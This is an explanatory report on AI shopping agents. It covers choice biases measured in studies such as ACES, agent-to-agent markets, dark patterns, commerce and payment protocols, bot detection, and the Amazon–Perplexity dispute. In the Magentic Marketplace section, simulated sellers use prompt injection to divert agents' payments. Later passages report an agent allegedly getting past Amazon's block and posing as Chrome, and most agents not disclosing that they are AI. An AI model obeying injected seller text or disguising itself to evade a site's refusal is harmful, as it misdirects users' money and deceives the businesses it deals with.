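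For shopping, the most direct evidence would be how often people cancel or return the orders their agents place, compared with similar orders they place themselves. These rates would still miss some failures, because a customer may keep an adequate television without learning that the agent overlooked a better one. They also would not show whether the agent favours one brand among several equally suitable ones.

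## How agents choose among options and what sways them

In the earbuds purchase, 38 products fell within the price limit, and the agent opened two of them, but the instruction did not determine which two. The store had already ranked all 38, and the agent started at the top of that ranking, much as a person would have. An agent can therefore complete an order without a mistake and still choose a product because of its place on the page, a badge beside its name or a phrase in its description.

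### The ACES experiment

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured these influences in a simulated store called ACES. The store showed eight products in two rows of four, with their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot of the page and an instruction to buy a good product for someone who had given no particular requirements. It could not open product pages.

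For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios. In each one, they shuffled the products, randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining" badge. Shuffling makes it possible to tell whether shoppers respond to a product or to its position, which is hard in a real store because the best products tend to be near the top.

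The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard method for inferring from people's choices how much each feature counts. In simplified notation, it gives product $j$ in scenario $i$ a score:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \beta_{\text{badge}} \cdot b_{ij} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln p_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, r_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}} \ln n_{ij} + \theta_j$$

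Here $x_{ij}$ records the product's row and column, $b_{ij}$ its badges, $p_{ij}$ its price, $r_{ij}$ its rating and $n_{ij}$ its number of reviews. $\theta_j$ stands for everything else about the product, such as its brand. The coefficients, written $\beta$, show how strongly the agent responds to each feature. The probability that the agent chooses product $j$ is then:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

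If two products on the same page differ in only one feature, the odds of the agent choosing one over the other are $e$ raised to the difference in their scores. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient is 1.045 for the top row and 1.122 for the first column, both measured against the last place in the bottom row. GPT-4.1 is therefore $e^{1.045 + 1.122} \approx 8.7$ times as likely to choose a product in the top left corner as an identical one in the bottom right. On a page of eight identical products, it would choose the top left one about 37 per cent of the time and the bottom right one about 4 per cent.

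The table gives the factor by which each change multiplies a product's odds, calculated from the published coefficients:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column instead of fourth | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Third column instead of fourth | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
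| "Overall Pick" badge | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" badge | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Twice as many reviews | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Price higher by 10 per cent | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" coefficient of 1.897 multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 6.7. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge would raise its chance to about 43 per cent. The "Sponsored" coefficient of −0.263 cuts the odds by about 23 per cent, which would lower the same product's chance from 10 to 7.9 per cent.

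GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products that were in the top row, cheaper or more highly rated, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth, so a store could not put a product in the best position for all three.

Advertising can still help a product despite the "Sponsored" penalty, because advertisers usually pay for a better position as well as the label. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row and labelling it as sponsored would roughly triple its odds of being chosen. In the earlier flight experiment, models often recommended a sponsor, but the assistant's operator had encouraged them to do so in a hidden prompt. The label in ACES was only a fact about the listing, so the two findings are compatible.

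Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much more a seller with a given advantage could charge without losing sales. For GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost $e^{1.045/1.612} \approx 1.91$ times as much, a rise of 91 per cent. The figure is 113 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger figures call for some caution because they are extrapolations. The experiment rarely doubled a product's price, and about two thirds of the random changes left it between 26 per cent lower and 35 per cent higher.

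The vague instruction probably increased all these effects. An agent with no stated requirements has to choose using whatever the page offers. The layout has less influence when the user makes a specific request, such as a waterproof mousepad under $15.

### Missed bargains, concentration and model updates

Some of the agents' choices were plainly worse for the customer. When Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products that were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9 per cent of the time and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed 64 per cent of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29 per cent of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In some cases the model identified the difference but dismissed it, for example by calling the lower price a display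 error.

The models also concentrated their purchases on a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the other two models. None of the models bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. Human shoppers with equally vague wishes have different tastes, but copies of one model share tendencies. A popular agent could therefore move a large part of a market towards one brand, unless it knows enough about its users to choose differently for each.

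Those tendencies can change when a model is updated. While the study was under way, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had favoured the bottom row, but the release favoured the top. The most popular office lamp changed from one brand to another, and one washing machine brand's share fell by 25.6 percentage points, although the products and their prices were the same.

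The effects persisted in another test, where the agents received a plain list of product data with no web page layout or pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Products labelled "Overall Pick" were still more likely to be chosen, and those labelled "Sponsored" less likely. Stores that send agents structured data will therefore still have to decide which product to list first.

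Instructions only partly helped. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When also told to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but they still favoured some positions.

### Whether newer models have the same biases

The models in those experiments date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. In a later poster, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects differed between models, sponsored labels reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and the platform's endorsement increased them considerably.

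Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but this effect was smaller than in people. Unlike people, they inspected products in the middle of the list least. This seems to be the same weakness that often leads language models to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

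Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. Every model that penalized options in the middle of the list did so less when it reasoned more. Two people using the same model could therefore get different amounts of bias, depending on how much computation the agent's maker was willing to pay for.

Besides its position, the website a result comes from may also sway an agent's choice. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents searched the web and chose from the results. To cancel out the effect of position, Song and colleagues repeated each choice with the list rotated until every result had appeared in every place. They then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements.

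Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. GPT-5.6-Luna selected Walmart's products 24 percentage points more often than those of an average website. Ten models favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

A preference for a familiar website is not always a mistake, since a shop's name can say something about its deliveries and returns. But the preference often outweighed the request itself. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from a website the model avoided, the agent picked the worse one 68 per cent of the time. With the websites the other way round, this happened 2 per cent of the time, and with two neutral websites 19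 per cent. (These are medians across models and types of request.)

Agents preferred products from certain websites partly because of the website's name. When Song and colleagues kept a product's title and description the same but changed the website it was attributed to, agents selected it more often under a favoured website than under one they avoided. This preference may come from training. If the better of two examples usually comes from the same website, a model can learn to treat the website as a sign of quality. Agents relied more on the website when a listing lacked information, and adding the missing information reduced the preference.

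Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences for particular websites than older ones did, so newer models are not consistently less biased. More reasoning can help an agent read a whole list, but it does not necessarily correct the agent's assumptions about the names on it.

### How sellers can write for agents

Sellers can take advantage of these tendencies. In another part of the ACES study, Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title to appeal more to a shopping agent. They gave GPT-4.1 the competing products and their sales, and did not allow it to invent features. They then ran the same 200 shuffled trials with the new title.

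On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but a few made a large one. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. The same title raised its share by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

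Only one seller in each category rewrote its title. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so if every seller did the same, the average gain would be zero. Shoppers might still benefit if the new titles were clearer, but they would lose if sellers only learned which words make a particular model more likely to pick a product.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on individual sentences. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time:

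$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

$S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction $g$ more, and PE, the price equivalent, is the smallest premium at which that share falls to one half. On GPT-4o, a claim that 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones was worth 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The table gives the price equivalents of several sentences for three models, in per cent:

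| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 |

For the last sentence, the other product's description said that 1 out of 10 buyers returned it. The two sentences contain the same information, so a model that pays more for one of them is responding only to the wording. The other sentences are harder to judge. If experts really recommend the headphones, paying more for them may be reasonable, but the seller wrote the sentence and the model had no way to check it. GPT-4o's response did at least depend on whether the expertise was relevant, since a recommendation from audio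 experts was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine.

In the same study, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent to the models that were highly sensitive to price. The choice of products helps explain why position seems to matter so much more in ACES, which gives 91 per cent for GPT-4.1's top row. Buecheler and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical products, so a small price difference stood out. The eight products in ACES also differed in brand, rating and reviews, which makes the right choice less obvious and lets position have more influence. Most real searches are more like ACES. Buecheler and colleagues also used mainly older models, so their method may remain useful longer than their exact figures.

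### When agents trade with other agents

Sellers can also have agents, which answer questions and make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Microsoft, simulates a market in which both sides use agents. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search for businesses, send messages, receive offers and pay. At first, it does not know what each business charges or which businesses have everything the customer wants.

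A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

$V$ is what the meal is worth to the customer, which is set at twice its average price. $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price paid. If the flautas cost $11 on average, $V$ is $22. Buying them for $10 scores 12 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but −10 if it lacks the required live music. Total welfare is the sum of these scores.

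The market had no human shoppers, so the researchers compared the agents with simple rules. When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a rule that bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for amenities. Much of the agents' success therefore depended on the search engine that supplied their options.

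When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more reasoning. The result still casts some doubt on the common argument that agents will help people because they can consider far more options.

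Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business to reply, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was about 4.5-fold. Replying quickly helped a business much as a high position on a web page does, while the order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

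Accepting the first offer does no harm if later offers are no better, but an agent that never waits has no way to check. The bias may also help explain why agents have trouble with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. A market could reduce the problem by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. The bias would remain, but businesses would no longer gain from replying a second faster.

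Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, false claims of popularity, warnings about competitors' hygiene, and prompt injection (text written to look like an instruction to the agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

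The customers in this market were invented, and the researchers knew exactly what each one wanted. Anthropic's *Project Deal* instead used real people and their possessions. Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The volunteers' agents then bargained with each other in a Slack channel, and the volunteers exchanged the goods. With real participants, researchers can ask whether people are happy with a deal, which is impossible in a simulation.

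### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is the $29 protection plan that the store added to the cart during the earbuds purchase. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for such designs more often than people do.

The researchers wrote 123 dark patterns of nine types and used a browser extension to insert them into 55 live consumer websites as the pages loaded, so every participant saw the same designs on otherwise real pages. Each of the 313 tasks required the participant to deal with one of these patterns. On a pizza restaurant's site, for example, the extension added a fake "Start building your pizza" button marked "Sponsored", and any participant who clicked it failed. Five agents and 29 people took part, and most of the people did not realise that the researchers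 had added anything.

People and agents were vulnerable to similar manipulative designs. Both avoided three types less than half the time: preselected options, confusing wording such as double negatives, and hidden information about costs or alternatives. Both avoided four other types more than 85 per cent of the time: fake reviews and other false signs of popularity, buttons that make one choice look more important, messages meant to make the user feel guilty, and demands for an unrelated action such as creating an account.

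In all three successful types, nothing on the page seems to need attention. An agent can reach the checkout without ever looking at a pre-ticked box. A guilt-inducing message, by contrast, interrupts the task, and an agent with a clear instruction can decline.

Claims about popularity probably matter most where the instruction leaves the choice open. Buecheler and colleagues found that such claims could have a large effect, but their models had to choose between two nearly identical products and had little else to go on. The agents in SusBench, which resisted fake popularity, had a specific task.

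On this evidence, agents protect their users from dark patterns about as well as the users would protect themselves. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who hands over a purchase also gives up the chance to notice an unwanted extra. An approval screen that lists every item and charge would partly restore that chance.

### The agent attention economy

Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe an "agent attention economy", in which shops and other services compete for an agent to select them from a list or call on them during a task, much as they now compete for people's clicks.

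Like people, agents can consider only a limited number of options, although for different reasons. A person gets tired or bored, while an agent is limited by cost, time and the amount of text its model can handle. One simulated store that researchers use for testing has 1.18 million products. If each description took 100 tokens, an agent would have to read 118 million tokens to consider them all, so some program has to narrow them down first.

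Platforms may look for new ways to earn money from this competition, since sponsored places lose value when no person sees them. In ACES, the platform's own endorsement swayed agents more than any other badge, so platforms would have a reason to sell endorsements instead of advertising space. If they did, the badge would no longer be good evidence of quality, and agents would have to learn to discount it too. Abdollahpouri and colleagues raise a similar concern about paid influence hidden in the data that agents read.

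This competition will affect some recommendations more than others. Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose three questions for deciding how much of a choice a person can hand over to an agent: whether the person can state their preferences in advance, whether software can check the result, and how serious and reversible a mistake would be. Reordering the usual printer paper is easy on all three counts. A present for a sister's birthday is difficult on the first two, so an agent might suggest a few ideas, but the person should choose. Family health insurance falls in between, because software can check many of its terms but a bad choice is expensive.

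### What recommenders would have to change

Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue that a recommender for agents would need to accept explicit conditions, such as a maximum price and an arrival time, and return data showing which conditions each option meets and where the information came from. It would also need to respond quickly, because an agent may request recommendations many times during one task.

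One suggested measure of success to replace clicks is regret, the difference in value between the best available option and the one the agent chose. Suppose two flights meet all of a traveller's conditions and differ only in price, one at $320 and the other at $380. An agent that books the $380 flight has a regret of $60, even though it completed the task. The recommender is at fault if it left the cheaper flight off the list it gave the agent; otherwise, the agent is. Where users still approve the final choice, designers could also measure how often users overrule the agent.

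Recommenders will probably have to serve both people and agents for some time. A travel site could show flights to people on a page and send the same flights to agents as data, but it might need to order them differently for each. Choosing an order for agents is harder because the ACES results show that agents built on different models favour different positions in the list. The simplest response would be to shuffle equally good options, so that no seller gains from a model's position bias.

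*Recommender Systems Should Now Be Designed Towards Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that recommenders should rank an agent's possible next actions as well as products. These would include checking a detail, asking the user and passing the decision to somebody else. In its example, an agent has to order a replacement laptop charger from a company's catalogue and has seven possible next steps. It has time to consider only the first two. If "submit the order" comes before "check compatibility", the agent may order the wrong charger without ever considering the check. In general, if the agent looks only at a set $P$ of highly ranked actions and the best action $x^*$ is not among them, then

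$$\max_{x \in P} U(x) < U(x^*)$$

where $U$ is the value of the outcome that each action leads to. The inequality is obvious once stated, but it explains why order can matter even in a list of seven.

According to the paper, a recommender would still be useful to an agent capable of reading everything and planning for itself, because reading everything would be slow and expensive and a store would not hand over its whole database. The store may also know something the agent cannot find out. In the charger example, 40 per cent of buyers have returned that model because of a recent defect, which the product page does not mention. A recommender with access to the returns data could move the compatibility check to the top.

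This example assumes the store has a reason to prevent bad orders. A company that runs a catalogue for its own employees does, but a shop that wants to clear its stock of faulty chargers does not. An agent that relies on the shop to decide when to stop and check lets the shop control one of the agent's main safeguards. Ranking checks alongside purchases therefore makes most sense when the agent's side does the ranking, perhaps with the shop's data as one input.

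### A social network where the users are agents

All these proposals assume that agents have stable preferences a recommender can serve. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested that assumption on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026. Like Reddit, it has thousands of forums on different subjects, but AI agents write the posts and people can only watch.

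The data covered ten weeks, 175,000 agents and about 2.4 million posts. Li and colleagues trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks and used them to predict which new forums each agent would join in the tenth. Each method recommended ten forums per agent, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the new forums an agent joined that were among those ten.

| Method | What it uses | Recall |
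|---|---|---|
| Forum similarity | Which forums tend to share members | 2.36% |
| Popularity | The most active forums, the same for everyone | 2.32% |
| Learned user profile | A profile inferred from each agent's past activity | 1.53% |
| User similarity | What similar agents did | 1.52% |
| Content | Forums that resemble the agent's own posts | 0.56% |

Li and colleagues tried to predict which forums agents would join. Recommending the most popular forums to every agent worked better than trying to learn what each one liked. Using the agents' descriptions of themselves did not help either. For example, an agent described as interested in cryptocurrency did not reliably join forums about it. The predictions remained about as accurate when the test data came several weeks after the training data, whereas predictions about human users usually get worse as their tastes change.

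All the recall figures are low, partly because most agents had joined very few forums. But a lack of data cannot fully explain the result, because the learned profiles fell even further behind the simpler methods among agents with at least 100 recorded posts and comments. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the agents run on the same few language models, remember little between sessions and have no instructions about what they should like to read.

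The result may not carry over to shopping. An agent on Moltbook mostly acts on its own behalf, while an agent that buys earbuds is supposed to represent a customer's preferences. If the agent has those preferences and passes them on, the recommender can use them to personalise its suggestions. Otherwise, the recommender may learn more about the language model than about the customer.

Agents could also make recommendations worse for people who do not use agents. Li and colleagues warn that on platforms with both kinds of user, agents' activity may get into the data that recommenders use to learn human tastes. If many agents click on the first result by default, a recommender that counts those clicks as evidence of quality will keep that result first for everyone.

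## How agents get into websites and pay

A shop can show recommendations on its own site without anyone else's permission. An agent that buys something needs another company to send it pages, accept a login and take a payment. That company can block the purchase, however capable the agent is. Record stores blocked BargainFinder in 1995 even though it only read their prices.

Agents can now place an order in two ways. They can use the web pages a store built for people, or they can use a commerce protocol, a shared standard for software to order and pay, if the store supports it.

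### Using the store's own pages

The earbuds purchase described earlier went through the store's own pages. The store charged the saved card as it would for any customer, and it may not have known that software had done the clicking.

This method requires access to the user's account, and agents differ in where they get it. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer, where the user is already logged in. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The requests to the store still come from the user's browser, over the user's internet connection. Muse and Dots work on computers in the cloud, so their requests come from machines the user doesn't own, and the login has to be available on those machines.

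### Using a commerce protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. With this protocol, the same purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The store supplies a file of its products, with prices, descriptions and stock levels, and keeps it up to date.
2. The user asks ChatGPT for earbuds and picks the $179 pair from those it shows.
3. ChatGPT sends the store's server the product number, the quantity and the delivery address.
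4. The server returns the delivery options, the tax and the total, $193.32.
5. The user approves the total, and a payment company issues a token, a code that stands in for the card.
6. ChatGPT sends the token to the store. The store decides whether to accept the order, collects the money and returns an order number.

The agent doesn't need to find a button or close a pop-up. The store remains the seller and handles delivery and returns.

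Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify and several large retailers, in January 2026. A store publishes a list of the functions it supports, and the agent uses the ones they both support. If an order needs something the agent can't handle, the store can send a link so the user can finish on the store's website.

| | Store's own pages | Commerce protocol |
|---|---|---|
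| Coverage | Any store whose pages the agent can operate, unless the store blocks it | Only stores that have adopted the protocol and that the agent's maker includes |
| Control over what the user sees | The agent's maker, although the store's layout still influences the agent | The agent's maker, using product data from the store |
| Control over price and terms | The store | The store |
| What the agent's maker can learn | Anything on the pages the agent opens, which may include past orders | The request, the product, the address and the state of the order |
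| What the store can learn | Every page the agent opens, though perhaps not that an agent opened it | The order, but little about what else the user considered |
| Who can refuse | The store, if it can detect the agent | The store or the agent's maker |

Protocols avoid the fragile page-reading code that held back shopping agents in the 1990s. But they depend on stores' cooperation, so a user whose preferred earbuds are sold at a store that hasn't joined won't see them in the chat. They also let the agent's maker decide which stores to include and which of their products to show first, which gives it some of the power a shop has over its own shelves.

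### Spending limits and payment tokens

An agent that pays with a card saved in the user's store account can usually spend up to the bank's limit. The card carries no information about what the user asked for, so if the user asked for one pair of earbuds and the agent bought ten, the bank would pay for all ten unless the harness stopped the agent for approval first.

A payment token can carry its own limits. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the token specifies a maximum amount, a store and an expiry time, and it works for a single purchase. In simplified form, the payment company accepts a charge only if

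$$a \le L, \qquad m = m_0, \qquad t < T \qquad \text{and the token is unused}$$

Here $a$ is the amount charged, $L$ is the limit, $m$ is the store asking for the money, $m_0$ is the store named in the token, $t$ is the time of the charge and $T$ is the expiry time. Suppose the limit is the $193.32 the user approved for the earbuds. If the store then added its $29 protection plan, the charge would exceed the limit and fail. If the limit were the $250 the user originally mentioned, the charge would go through. Someone who stole the token could not spend it at another store.

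The token does not verify which item is ordered. White earbuds cost the same as black ones, so an order for the wrong colour would pass all the token's checks. The approval in Travelport's airline booking was stricter because it covered the exact itinerary as well as the price.

Limits matter most when the user isn't there to approve the total. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which works with its commerce protocol, lets users sign a mandate in advance, for example authorising an agent to buy noise-cancelling earbuds if the price falls below $150 before Christmas. The price and date limits are easy to enforce, but the product requirement is only as precise as the user's description.

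A user can limit an agent's spending without a commerce protocol, for example by giving the agent a virtual card number with a $200 limit to enter in an ordinary checkout form.

### How an agent can prove its identity

Browsers tell websites what they are in a short line of text, but any program can send the same line. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated visitors, replaces this claim with a digital signature. The agent's maker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other on its website. For each request, the agent's software computes

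$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}(d, t_0, t_1, n)$$

where $d$ is the address of the site it is visiting, $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid, and $n$ is a number used only once. The store looks up the public key and checks that $\sigma$ matches these details. Only someone with the private key could have produced a match. An impostor who copied the signature could not use it at another store, because $d$ would be wrong, or use it again at the same store, provided that the store remembers which values of $n$ it has already seen.

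Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. Visa keeps a directory of approved agents' keys, so a store doesn't have to decide which companies to trust. The signed message also indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, so a store could admit agents that have come to buy and turn away those that only collect prices. The message can also include information that helps the store recognise a returning customer.

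A valid signature shows whose software sent a request, but not whether the agent has understood its instructions. Signatures also help the store only if agents sign their requests, and few have had much reason to. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI, either to their users or to third parties such as websites.

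### Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

A store has to infer which of its visitors are unsigned agents. An agent on the user's own computer is hard to recognise by its network address or browser, because it shares both with the user. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether agents can be recognised by their behaviour instead. The study used a purpose-built website where visitors could book a flight, shop and write in a forum. Seven agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, carried out 1,000 trials each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

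The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Browser features were of limited use when several agents had the same kind of browser, but behaviour was much more revealing. Some agents pasted whole passages of text instead of typing them as people did, jumped to a button without moving the mouse towards it, or scrolled in sudden leaps. A classifier trained on these recordings detected all seven agents, while the bot detector sold by Cloudflare, a large internet security company, detected only one.

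The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because the classifier was trained on examples of the same seven agents, while Cloudflare's product has to work on millions of sites without locking people out. Students also don't represent everyone who shops online. Someone who navigates by keyboard or uses a password manager could produce some of the same signals as an agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could make their agents type and scroll more like people.

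While agents are rare, even a detector with a small error rate would flag a large share of humans among the visitors it catches. Suppose 100 of a store's 10,000 visitors are agents, and its detector flags 99 per cent of agents and 1 per cent of people. It would flag 99 agents and 99 people, so if the store blocked everyone flagged, half of them would be ordinary customers.

### Which retailers let agents in

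Large retailers have different policies on AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns Coach, sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents off its own checkout. Walmart let shoppers choose its products in Google's Gemini, then had its own agent, Sparky, take over the basket. This lets Walmart reach people who start shopping elsewhere and still deal with them directly when they buy.

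Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own. Its most prominent target is Meta's Muse, which Amazon began blocking on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Users who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

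Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, that Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit its site, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords, but Meta could still store them where the language model cannot read them. Customers would then depend on Meta as well as Amazon to keep their passwords secure.

Amazon also complains that customers who send an agent lose the personalisation on its pages and see products chosen without regard to their shopping history. This puts Amazon's recommender in direct conflict with agents such as Muse. Customers may prefer to do without the recommender, particularly if Muse has information about their tastes from elsewhere, but an agent without that information could well choose worse.

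Amazon may also have a financial motive. It made $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue, according to a *Forbes* figure cited by TechSpot. Much of that depends on people looking at sponsored products. Amazon could lose some of this revenue, but that doesn't prove its security concerns are a pretext. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

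An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which are supposed to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's menu to the public, whereas Muse acts for one person who already has an Amazon account. The same principle would also apply to Amazon's own Buy for Me agent, which buys from other companies' websites.

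### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of such refusals is Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that it told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store and that a Perplexity executive denied Comet was an agent. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, later sent a formal demand to stop, and sued in November. Amazon also alleges that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

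Amazon relied on two laws against computer intrusion, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a similar Californian statute. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information, and that Amazon lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon wrote in its complaint that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

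In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The order barred Perplexity's agents from those accounts and, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports, required the company to destroy the data it had obtained. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it on 17 March while considering Perplexity's appeal.

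The central question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared Comet to the Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another view, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

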